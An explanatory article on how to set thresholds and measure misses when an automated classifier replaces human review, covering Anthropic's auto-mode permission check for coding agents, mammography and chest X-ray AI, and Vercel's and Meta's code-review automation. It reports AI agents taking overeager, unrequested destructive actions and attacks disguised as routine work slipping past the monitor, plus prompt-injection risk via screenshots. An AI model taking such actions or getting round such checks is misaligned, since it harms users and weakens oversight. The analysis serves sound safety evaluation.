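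The fast stage of auto mode's permission classifier has an instruction to lean towards blocking, so its threshold is part of its prompt. Anthropic can't adjust that threshold without changing the text the model reads, which might also change how the model judges danger. A classifier that reports a probability, with the threshold applied in code, avoids this problem. The developer still has to check that cases with a score of 1% are harmful about 1% of the time, or use the score only to rank cases.

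### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Choosing setting C because it missed 2% of harmful cases in a test leaves open the possibility that the test was lucky. Neyman–Pearson classification, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, chooses the threshold so that luck is unlikely to explain the result. It puts a firm limit on one kind of error, here the miss rate, and then makes as few errors of the other kind as it can. A common version works as follows:

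1. Collect a calibration set of *n* harmful cases that had no part in training the classifier.
2. Choose a limit on the miss rate, such as 5%, and a confidence level, such as 95%.
3. Find the largest number of misses, *m*, for which a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would have no more than a 5% chance of missing *m* or fewer of the *n* cases.
4. Score the calibration cases and set the threshold at the score that is *m* + 1 from the bottom, so that it clears *m* of them.

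The calculation in step 3 is the exact binomial bound from the previous section, and it requires the same number of cases. With 59 harmful cases and a 5% limit, *m* is 0, so the threshold is the lowest score of any harmful case. With fewer than 59, even that threshold isn't strict enough, and the classifier can't clear any cases under this method.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs fewer cases. It uses the highest threshold at which

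(misses in the calibration set + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit

The extra 1 counts the next harmful case as a miss. This method keeps the miss rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the miss rate at the threshold from a particular set can exceed the limit.

Suppose the company has 200 harmful cases for calibration, and settings A, B and C clear 40, 16 and 4 of them. The table shows how many of the 200 the classifier may clear under each method.

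| Limit on the miss rate | Neyman–Pearson, 95% confidence | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 19 |
| 5% | 4 | 9 |
| 2% | 0 | 3 |
| 1% | No threshold qualifies | 1 |

With a 10% limit, conformal risk control accepts setting B. Neyman–Pearson classification doesn't, because setting B missed 8% of the calibration cases, which is too close to the limit to rule out a true miss rate above 10%. Both methods accept setting C with a 5% limit, but neither accepts it with a 2% limit, even though it missed exactly 2%.

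The difference between the guarantees is large. If the company used conformal risk control with a 10% limit and chose the threshold that cleared 19 of the 200, its true miss rate would have about a 47% chance of being above 10%. That might be acceptable to a company that recalibrates every week with new cases, because good and bad weeks would average out. A company that keeps one threshold for a year has more reason to use the Neyman–Pearson method.

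Both methods need scores that separate cases finely. If a classifier outputs only yes or no, there may be no threshold that clears 12 of the 200, and the developer has to use one that clears fewer.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Both guarantees assume that future harmful cases and those in the calibration set are drawn at random from the same source. This is hard to arrange for real traffic, because the company would have to read about 1,000,000 random cases to find 200 harmful ones. If it uses past incidents or synthetic cases instead, the guarantees apply only to cases like those.

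Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's sample. Under the Neyman–Pearson method, 52 actions are too few to support a 5% limit on the miss rate, even if auto mode had missed none. Conformal risk control would allow at most one miss at that limit.

Even a random sample goes out of date when the mix of harmful cases changes. Suppose eight of the 200 harmful calibration cases were attacks disguised as routine work, and setting C missed four of those and none of the rest, for a miss rate of 2%. If attackers learn which requests get through and disguised attacks grow to half of all harmful cases, the miss rate will rise to 25%, although neither the classifier nor the threshold has changed. A new version of the agent could shift the mix in the same way without any attacker.

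The guarantee also applies only to the average over all harmful cases, so a company that wants a limit for severe cases needs a separate calibration set of severe cases. If it uses a single threshold for all cases, it should use the lowest of the thresholds its limits require.

The limit doesn't cover harmful cases that the reference standard wrongly labels harmless or that never reach the classifier. Repeated runs of one scenario don't count as separate calibration cases.

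Neither guarantee limits the amount of review, so the company has to test the chosen threshold on ordinary traffic to find out how many cases its reviewers would receive.

### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

A developer with 50 harmful cases could set the threshold at the lowest of their scores and report that the classifier caught all 50. That would be true of any classifier, because the developer chose the threshold to catch those 50. On new harmful cases, the miss rate would be about 2% on average, with a one in 20 chance of being above 5.8%.

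In the patch-review study, Kudum and colleagues chose the cutoff for the second model's warnings that gave the highest total of sensitivity and specificity on one set of 160 patches. They then tested the same cutoff on two other sets.

| Set of patches | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the cutoff (160) | 51.3% | 72.5% | 123.8% |
| Second calibration set (160) | 48.8% | 56.2% | 105.0% |
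| Final test set (400) | 54.5% | 65.0% | 119.5% |

On the second set, the cutoff did barely better than a coin flip, which would score 100% in total. Some of the drop may be due to chance in the second set, but we should expect a drop, because choosing the best of many cutoffs favors one that happens to suit the particular cases used to choose it.

Step 3 of the Neyman–Pearson method accounts for the same cases being used to set the threshold. But the method's guarantee fails if the developer has already used those cases for something else, such as rewording the classifier's instructions or choosing between two models. A separate test set catches such mistakes. Its cases should come from different sources than the cases used to set the threshold. Kudum and colleagues put all the patches from one code repository into the same set, so that a cutoff fitted to a project's peculiarities wouldn't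 be tested on that project. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to keep all the actions from one user or one incident in the same set.

The test set also has to be large enough that a good classifier is likely to pass. The smallest test for a 5% limit has 59 cases and allows no misses. Setting C, with a true miss rate of 2%, has only about a 30% chance of passing it. With 200 cases and up to four misses allowed, that chance rises to about 63%. If Setting C fails, the company can lower the threshold, but it then needs new cases for the next test.

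### When no threshold is good enough

Under each of these methods, the best choice can be to have the classifier clear nothing. Under a cost-based rule, this happens when even the safest-looking cases are too likely to be harmful, as in the patch-review study with 10-to-1 costs. At setting C, one cleared case in 200,000 is harmful. If a harmful case does more damage than 200,000 reviews would cost, the company would do better to review every case than to use setting C.

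Under a fixed limit on the miss rate, a classifier may save no review if some harmful cases look harmless. Hypothetical classifier X gives ten of the 200 harmful cases lower scores than any harmless case. It can't get its miss rate below 5% without flagging every harmless case, so it would save no review under a 3% limit. More calibration data wouldn't help, because the scores don't contain the information needed to tell those ten cases from harmless ones. The classifier would need additional information, such as a record of who owns the files that an agent wants to delete.

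If the company requires a statistical guarantee, it may have too few harmful cases to show that any threshold is safe. The classifier might be excellent, and collecting more cases could confirm this. Until then, the company lacks the evidence to justify removing human review.

A threshold can also pass every test but clear too few cases to be worth using. The New Orleans Criteria for head injuries missed no severe lesions in the larger Dutch study, but a hospital might reasonably decide that avoiding 4.1% of scans doesn't justify training its staff to use the criteria.

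A classifier that isn't good enough to clear cases can still sort them so that reviewers see the most suspicious first, as long as they eventually read them all. The company could also test the classifier separately on specific kinds of case, such as commands that affect a single temporary file, and let it clear only the kinds it handles well. If people can't read all the remaining cases, the company can limit what unreviewed actions can do, as Codex's sandbox does, or refuse them.

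## Comparing the classifier with the review it replaces

The miss rates so far count every harmful case a classifier clears, including those the reviewers would also have let through. If a user would have approved a destructive command, a classifier that approves it in their place makes the outcome no worse. A company considering removing a review therefore needs to know which harmful cases that review catches.

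### Gross and net misses

A gross miss is any harmful case that the classifier clears. A net miss is a gross miss that the removed review would have caught. Bernstein and colleagues built their mammography framework around this distinction. They calculate a gross and a net false omission rate, both with all cleared mammograms as the denominator.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
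| Mammograms cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Gross misses | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, radiologists also missed | 19 | 82 |
| Net misses | 30 | 141 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |

The net rates look tiny, as any false omission rate does when few people have the disease. The loss is more informative as a share of the cancers that the radiologists caught. When they read every mammogram, they caught 716 of the 864 cancers. Clearing cases at the lower threshold would have lost 4% of those 716, and clearing them at the higher threshold would have lost 20%.

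The number of net misses is probably more reliable than the number of gross misses. Doctors examined the patients whom radiologists called back, so they usually found any cancer those patients had. A cancer that the radiologists overlooked counts only if someone diagnosed it within a year, so some patients in the "healthy" column may have had a cancer that neither Mirai nor the radiologists noticed. Such a cancer would be a gross miss but not a net one.

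The net count helps a company decide whether to remove a review, but the company still needs the gross count to see how much harm remains. The net count also makes any classifier that replaces a bad review look better than it is. If the reviewers approve everything, even a classifier that clears everything has no net misses.

Using a classifier to clear mammograms without a radiologist's review can only reduce the number of cancers found, unless radiologists start to read the remaining mammograms differently. But auto mode can also stop harmful actions that the user would have approved, because it blocks the actions it flags without asking. A fair comparison has to weigh those gains against the harmful actions that auto mode allows but the user would have stopped.

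### Anthropic's test with paid testers

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is the most direct comparison of auto mode with human approval. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports that the testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from that number and the totals.

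| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands that it should have blocked (gross misses), but the testers would have caught only six of them (net misses). It also caught 800 that the testers would have let run. For these testers and commands, auto mode was far better than human review. How far the result applies to other users depends on why the testers did so badly.

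Fatigue partly explains why testers approved so many dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. But fatigue can't explain why they approved about 83% at the start. They worked in an environment that existed only for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed the setup was safe. Some may not have recognized the danger. A developer working on their own company's database has more to lose and knows the system better.

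Planting one dangerous command in every session may have had the opposite effect. Most real sessions probably contain none, so real users have even less reason to expect one. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% is less precise than it would be with 1,053 independent trials, as with repeated runs of one scenario.

The commands also suited the classifier. A user's main advantage over auto mode is knowing what they meant, which helps little when a command is dangerous regardless of intent. It matters much more for the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's first test, where auto mode mostly went wrong by misreading consent. Any action that an employee had refused but auto mode allowed was a net miss by definition. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the misses were of this kind, but the net share is probably well above the six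 in 116 found with the testers.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode stopped in the same sessions. Auto mode is unlikely to have scored well by blocking nearly everything, because its false alarm rate in the earlier test was 0.4%.

### Habitual and careful reviewers

In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. In August, it reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Both claims can be true because the August study compared auto mode with people who mostly clicked "approve".

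A careful reviewer who caught 95% of the 1,053 planted commands would miss 53, while auto mode missed 116. Replacing this reviewer with auto mode would therefore let through at least 63 dangerous commands that the reviewer would have caught. Any reviewer who catches more than 89% of these commands does better than auto mode.

Such reviewers may be rare. The direct evidence is thin, because *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of permission decisions, notes that no earlier research had examined how developers decide on a coding agent's individual requests as they arise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers in safety-critical work did this more often than others for six of the seven types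 of action. Of the developers who were aware of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The survey also relied on what developers said they do, and didn't measure how many dangerous commands they would approve.

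People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they want something different, but the rejections suggest that they read plans. A classifier that replaced human approval of plans would be compared with a much stronger reviewer than one that replaced human approval of commands.

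Some users have no review to replace. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Auto mode can't have a net miss in those sessions, and every harmful action it blocks is a gain. Switching to auto mode may do harm for careful reviewers, though, and an average over all users could hide that, so a company should estimate net misses for each group separately. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

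### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic studied its users' sessions from May and June 2026 and estimated the rate of serious unrequested harm at 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, so the study avoids the main weakness of the experiment with paid testers.

Both percentages, however, include only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged. The share of all sessions with such harm is at least

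share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

If the pipeline flags 1% of sessions in both modes, there are 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 24 with auto mode. If it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the figures are 63 and 72, so auto mode has the higher rate. The rates would be equal if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish what share of sessions the pipeline flags in each mode, or how much harm occurs in unflagged sessions.

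The shares may well differ. Auto mode lets agents work longer without stopping, so each session contains more actions that could trigger a flag. If the pipeline also flags sessions for dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked, many flagged auto mode sessions would contain no actual harm, which would lower the 2.4%.

Users also chose their own approval mode, and those who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for production systems, where errors do the most damage. The manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. Some of those sessions may have had little human review, because many users have rules that let broad classes of commands run without a prompt.

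It is also unclear whether the grading model counted an action as unrequested harm when the user had approved it. A user may understand a request to delete rows from a production database and agree to it, without having asked for the deletion beforehand. If the model counted such cases, the 6.3% includes decisions that users made knowingly. The difference between the modes held at every severity level Anthropic tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but any of these biases could affect all the levels at once.

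### When a reviewer still checks what the classifier flags

When flagged cases go to a reviewer, the result depends on how the classifier's mistakes overlap with the reviewer's. Mastrianni and colleagues prove, for a broad class of statistical models, that a rule-out process works better when the classifier and the reviewer agree more about harmful cases and less about harmless ones.

If a case is stopped only when both the classifier and the human reviewer flag it, a harmful case gets through whenever either one misses it. Together they therefore miss the fewest harmful cases when they miss the same ones, and raise the fewest false alarms when they flag different harmless cases.

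Suppose there are 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases. The classifier flags 80 of the harmful cases and 100 of the harmless ones, and a reviewer who read every case would flag the same number of each. The table shows the results if the reviewer reads only the cases the classifier flags.

| | Same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes | Different mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases caught, of 100 | 80 | 64 | 60 |
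| Net misses | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| False alarms, of 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The best result, 80 harmful cases caught and no false alarms, occurs when the classifier and the reviewers make the same mistakes on harmful cases and different mistakes on harmless ones. The worst, 60 caught and 100 false alarms, occurs when they make different mistakes on harmful cases and the same mistakes on harmless ones. The classifier's own sensitivity is 80% in both scenarios.

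The Mirai data show both effects. At a threshold of 0.20, Mirai flagged 641 of the 864 cancers, and radiologists caught 716 when they read everything. If Mirai's mistakes had been unrelated to the radiologists', a radiologist reading only Mirai's flags would have caught about 531 cancers. The actual figure is 575, because Mirai and the radiologists tended to catch the same cancers. They also tended to flag the same healthy patients, so the process would have called back 3,373 healthy patients, compared with about 2,300 if their false alarms had been unrelated.

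Mastrianni and colleagues found more favourable conditions in data from a Swedish hospital. The correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologists' decisions was 0.67 for patients with cancer and 0.07 for healthy ones. When the AI cleared about half of the healthy patients, sensitivity fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any of four breast-density groups, and specificity rose by four to seven points. In data from Atlanta, where the correlations were 0.40 and 0.09, an AI that cleared 70% of the healthy patients reduced sensitivity from 76.3% to 62.2%. Correlation isn't the only cause of the difference between the two results, because the AI was better than the radiologists in the Swedish data and worse in the Atlanta data.

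In a third dataset, from the Netherlands, the AI was much better than the radiologist. The two together did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone, because the radiologist could overrule the AI's correct flags. The same thing would have happened if auto mode had sent Anthropic's testers the 937 commands it flagged, because they would have approved 800 of them.

If a clearing classifier and the human reviewers mostly agree about which cases are harmful, adopting the classifier loses few of the harmful cases that the reviewers would catch, but the cases that both miss still get through. A company that can keep its full review and wants to catch more harm should look for a classifier that misses different harmful cases from its reviewers. If a case then counts as harmful when either the classifier or a reviewer flags it, the process in the example catches 80 harmful cases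 when both make the same mistakes and all 100 when their mistakes are different.

### Trials in which people read fewer scans

All of these mammography figures come from simulations on old scans. Several newer studies have tested AI in working screening programmes, though most kept at least one human reader for every scan.

In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues screened 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a strategy in which the AI declared low-risk scans normal and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Screening with this strategy detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading by two radiologists. The share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

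Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* explains that the team used both strategies on the same women's scans. Radiologists read the low-risk scans as part of standard screening, so no patient depended on the AI alone. The roughly 31 extra cancers must have come from the other scans, where radiologists had the AI's help, because declaring a scan normal never finds a cancer. That increase is a net figure, so the AI could have cleared some scans with cancers that standard screening caught, as long as the extra cancers found in the other scans outnumbered them.

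*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a 2025 study of routine screening in Germany, reports that the AI labelled 154,891 scans as normal in the group where radiologists used it. The radiologists, who could overrule the AI, called back 1,905 of these women, and 20 had breast cancer. If nobody had read those scans, the 20 cancers would have been net misses, about one for every 7,700 scans cleared, but 1,885 women would have been spared an unnecessary recall.

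The German system also had a "safety net" that prompted radiologists to look again at suspicious scans. Radiologists accepted its suggestion in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. A second radiologist also read the scans and might have found some of these cancers anyway. Even so, the safety net seems to have helped radiologists find more additional cancers than the AI would have missed by clearing scans.

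*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a much larger Norwegian study, used scans that two radiologists had read. It reports what would have happened if the AI had cleared the 70% with the lowest scores. The AI would have cleared 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening and 625 of the 1,812 that appeared between screenings. Only the 107 are net misses, which is 15% of the cancers it would have cleared, compared with 63% for Mirai at a threshold of 0.20. Many of the 625 may not have been visible on the scan.

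The net count also depends on how much review the AI replaces. Both radiologists had scored the scan above 2 in only 12 of the 107 cases, on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (high probability of cancer). A single radiologist might have missed some of the others, so there could be fewer net misses in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan.

Sweden's MASAI trial took a more cautious approach and compared whole screening processes. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a process in which the AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI process reduced the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers at screening. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that, over two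 years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference, roughly 82 cancers against 93, could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI process was not meaningfully worse.

Random assignment removes the need to work out what the old review would have done with each case, because the other group goes through that review. In the MASAI trial, the cancers that appeared between screenings include those that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. An AI company could randomly assign sessions to a classifier or to human approval and then count the harm in each group. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions would be much stronger with this design. However, the MASAI trial shows only that one reader with AI can replace two, not that AI can replace the last reader.

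In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an AI on chest X-rays for a year at five British hospital sites. This was a "silent trial", meaning that the AI's output didn't affect care. The AI classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts who reviewed its disagreements with the radiologists' reports found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all 63,083 X-rays. Among those the AI would have cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. All 31 are net misses, because a radiologist had reported something that the AI didn't flag. The comparison can't reveal findings that both missed, so the gross number could be higher.

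### How serious the misses are

A classifier and a reviewer can miss the same number of harmful cases but cause very different amounts of harm. Louis Plesner and his colleagues examined this in a 2024 Danish study, using one chest X-ray from each of 1,961 patients at four hospitals, according to the study's publisher, RSNA. Two specialist radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. Another radiologist, who didn't know the AI's output, graded missed findings as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant.

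Plesner's team set the AI's threshold so that it missed 12.8% of the abnormal X-rays, the same share as the hospitals' original reports. At that threshold, the AI made critical misses on 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, and the reports on 1.1%. The AI made no more critical misses than the reports at thresholds where it missed no more than 4.6% of abnormal X-rays overall, so it had to be much more sensitive than the radiologists to be equally safe for the worst findings. At 99% sensitivity, it would have cleared 17.5% of all X-rays.

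In Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, the researchers suggest that radiologists do better on serious findings because they know the patient's history and have earlier images, which the AI didn't receive. Auto mode has a similar disadvantage when the user knows who owns a file but it lacks that information.

The cases an AI misses aren't always more serious than the ones human reviewers miss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a small study with 95 cancers, the eight that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm, while the 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16.2 mm. Eight cancers are too few to establish a pattern, and size is only one sign of how dangerous a cancer is. A company that compares a classifier with its human reviewers should grade both sets of misses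 on the same scale, without telling the graders who or what missed each case.

### The attention of the remaining reviewers

A net miss count based on old decisions depends on reviewers treating the remaining cases as they did before. But removing the easy cases makes positive cases a larger share of what reviewers see. At a threshold of 0.20, Mirai would raise the share of scans with cancer from 0.76% to 2.2% among those left for review. At the imaginary company's setting A, reviewers who once saw one harmful case in 5,000 would see one in about 63.

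Bernstein and colleagues expect radiologists to find more cancers in such a group, because they would have fewer scans to read and would know that the AI had flagged each one as suspicious. For the same reasons, radiologists may also call back more healthy women. To allow for the extra cancers found, the researchers calculate an adjusted rate, which subtracts some of the cancers that Mirai flagged and radiologists originally missed.

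At the 0.20 threshold, there were 66 such cancers. If radiologists found 30% of them, the 141 net misses would fall to 121. Even finding all 66 wouldn't offset them. At the 0.05 threshold, there were 129, so finding 30% would add about 39 cancers and more than offset the 30 net misses. Radiologists would have to find at least 23% to break even. The 30% is an assumption, and Bernstein and colleagues say the true figure is unknown. They propose measuring it by having radiologists read scans with and without the AI at several thresholds.

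Seeing the classifier's label can also make people less careful. In the German study, radiologists in the control group read without the AI's help and found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that it would have labelled normal. At that rate, radiologists who could see the label should have found about 36 cancers in 154,891 such scans, but they found 20. They may have trusted the label and looked less closely, in which case the count of 20 net misses is too low. However, they called back a slightly larger share of these women than the control group did, 1.2% against 1.1%, which doesn't suggest carelessness. In the study, a bias in reading behaviour also gave the AI group more scans labelled normal, so the groups weren't fully comparable, and chance could explain much of the difference in cancers found.

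For coding agents, the decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that people who see fewer prompts might examine each one more carefully. Users who know a classifier has already checked most actions might instead become more trusting. A company can test this by giving reviewers the same harmful cases in a full queue and in one the classifier has shortened.

Whether clearing helps at all could depend on the result. Suppose the imaginary company's reviewers would catch only half of the 200 harmful cases, or 100, if they had to read all 1,000,000 cases. At setting A, they would see 160 of the harmful cases. If they still recognized half, they would catch 80, and the classifier would have made things worse. If the shorter queue let them recognize 90%, they would catch 144.

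## Checking the classifier once it is in use

A test measures how often one version of a classifier misses harmful cases in the traffic at the time of the test. The miss rate can change later if the cases change, the developer updates the agent or the classifier, people adapt to what the classifier clears, or the company extends the classifier to new products.

### Why a miss rate expires

A new version of the agent can change the mix of harmful cases, as can attackers, as described earlier. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news article, describes a study of about 7,500 runs of four coding agents. Swapping the underlying model within one agent changed, by up to 15.9 percentage points, how often it went beyond the user's request. In Claude Code, removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised the rate from 0% to 17.1%. After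 such an increase, a classifier with the same miss rate would let through more harmful actions. If the new actions were also harder to recognize, its miss rate would rise.

Even an update that improves the model can make the classifier miss cases it used to catch, so the developer has to repeat the test after each update. The developer can restore human approval until the results are in. Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac, writes that OpenAI at one point withheld automatic approval from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as an extra precaution.

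Users also change how they work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. Someone watching a single session might interrupt a harmful action that the classifier had cleared, but someone with four sessions open is less likely to see it in time. Anthropic also reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. If their agents take 25% more actions of the same kinds, a classifier with the same miss rate will miss 25% more harmful actions.

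The review that the classifier replaces can also change. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. As users check less, the number of net misses falls even if the classifier stays the same, so a company that tracks only net misses could wrongly conclude that the classifier has improved.

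### The extension of auto mode to other apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It put the notice at the top of its August article about Claude Code and said the article's data covered only Claude Code.

The extension includes Cowork, in which Claude carries out office tasks using a person's files, websites and connected services such as email. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says the company tested auto mode before making it the default in Claude Code, and used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. The guide warns that the automated check can miss risky actions, but neither it nor Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives a miss rate.

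The closest published evidence is the prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, which included web browser tasks. But Trajectory Labs ran those tasks in Claude Code with a browser connection it had built, and didn't test the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic may have tested the other apps without publishing the results.

The miss rate is likely to be different in Cowork for several reasons. Users can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer, whereas developers can often restore an earlier version of a file. Much of the context that Anthropic added to the classifier, such as whether a code repository is public, doesn't help it judge an email. When Claude uses a browser or the user's computer, the check can use the latest screenshot, which may help it predict what a click will do. But a screenshot can also contain text written by an attacker, and Claude Code's original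 design kept such text away from the classifier.

Coverage also differs. If a user has set a connected tool to "Always allow", the tool's actions skip the check unless its developer has marked the tool as destructive. Cowork asks for permission before permanently deleting files, but not when Claude controls the user's screen directly.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier in Claude Code can now also approve commands in plan mode. People use plan mode to have Claude explore a codebase before changing it, so an edit that would be harmless in an ordinary session could be an error there. Each new use of the classifier therefore needs its own target outcome and its own test.

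### Introducing a classifier in stages

A company can limit the damage from a flawed test of the classifier by introducing it in three stages. In the silent stage, the classifier classifies every case, but reviewers work as before and don't see its results. The company can then count the harmful cases that reviewers caught and the classifier would have cleared. This is also the company's last chance to see what reviewers decide about those cases without seeing the classifier's results.

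In the second stage, reviewers see the classifier's verdicts and can object to them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than in the first stage, because the verdicts may influence them, but the company learns how people respond to the verdicts. The classifier starts clearing cases only in the third stage.

Anthropic gives similar advice about Claude Approvals, a tool released in November 2026 that can approve changes to a company's code under a policy the company writes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic warns the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode before requiring the tool's approval for merging.

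The web hosting company Vercel went through all three stages in a code repository that receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that reviewers had been approving over half of these pull requests without comment. Vercel used Google's Gemini model to build a classifier that labels each change as high or low risk. For example, changes to payments or security should count as high risk, and changes to styling or documentation as low risk.

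In Vercel's first stage, a notice on each pull request displayed the classifier's label, so the stage wasn't completely silent. Vercel spent about three weeks rewriting the classifier's instructions until the classifier met its accuracy targets. Vercel doesn't say whether it then checked the accuracy on changes it hadn't used for the rewriting. In the second stage, the classifier posted its reasons and engineers could mark a label as incorrect. In the third, low-risk changes could merge without a reviewer, although engineers could still ask for one.

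Vercel reports that the classifier labels 92% of security changes as high risk. The other 8% can merge unread unless another rule stops them, such as one that always requires a person to review changes to protected files. Many of the changes in that 8% may be harmless, but the company would need to read them to find out.

### What 671 merges without a revert can show

During Vercel's trial, 671 low-risk changes merged without review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Vercel calculated that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes was at most 0.6%, below its safety limit of 1%.

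The 1% limit was lenient, because the revert rate could have more than doubled from 0.39% without exceeding it. But the result, no reverts in 671 changes, was stronger than the limit required. The table shows how likely that result would be at different true revert rates.

| True revert rate | Reverts expected in 671 changes | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.2% | 1.3 | 26% |
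| 0.39% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 0.78% | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 6.7 | 0.1% |

If the revert rate for reviewed changes really was 0.39%, the trial would almost certainly have detected a doubling. But that figure comes from only two reverts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.4%. If it was 0.1% and skipping review doubled it, the trial would still have had about a one in four chance of seeing no reverts.

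Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes a control group, but it didn't assign changes to the groups at random. Engineers could request review of any change, and they probably did more often when a change worried them. The unreviewed changes may therefore have been safer to begin with. Vercel also doesn't say how long it waited for reverts after each merge, and counting reverts misses much of the harm a change can do.

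The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare, severe failures. If one unreviewed change in 1,000 caused a serious outage, there would be about an even chance of seeing no such outage in a trial of this size. With more than 230 unreviewed changes merged each week, that rate would mean about one serious outage a month.

People at Vercel also seem to have adapted to the classifier. The average reviewer's workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have had more time, or the classifier's comments may have shown them what to look for. But they were about as likely as before to approve a high-risk change with hardly any scrutiny. Merges outside working hours and at weekends, when fewer colleagues may be around to notice a fault, also became more common.

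### Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system, RADAR. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 code changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's shared code. Most routes through RADAR have three checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, a risk score excludes changes that look likely to cause a production incident, and a language model reads what remains.

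Meta first used the risk score to let safer code changes through during busy periods such as holiday shopping, when some teams used to freeze nearly all changes. Meta says that more than 10,000 changes went through this way during one event in 2024. Those changes had presumably been through ordinary review. In RADAR, the same score helps decide whether anyone reviews a change at all, so its success during code freezes doesn't show that it is safe for this purpose.

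Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. These rates don't measure RADAR's misses, because RADAR received the safer changes.

Sorting alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. In the paper's example, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate is about one-thirteenth of the flagged group's before anyone reviews either group. RADAR's fixed rules remove additional risky changes, so selection could account for most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

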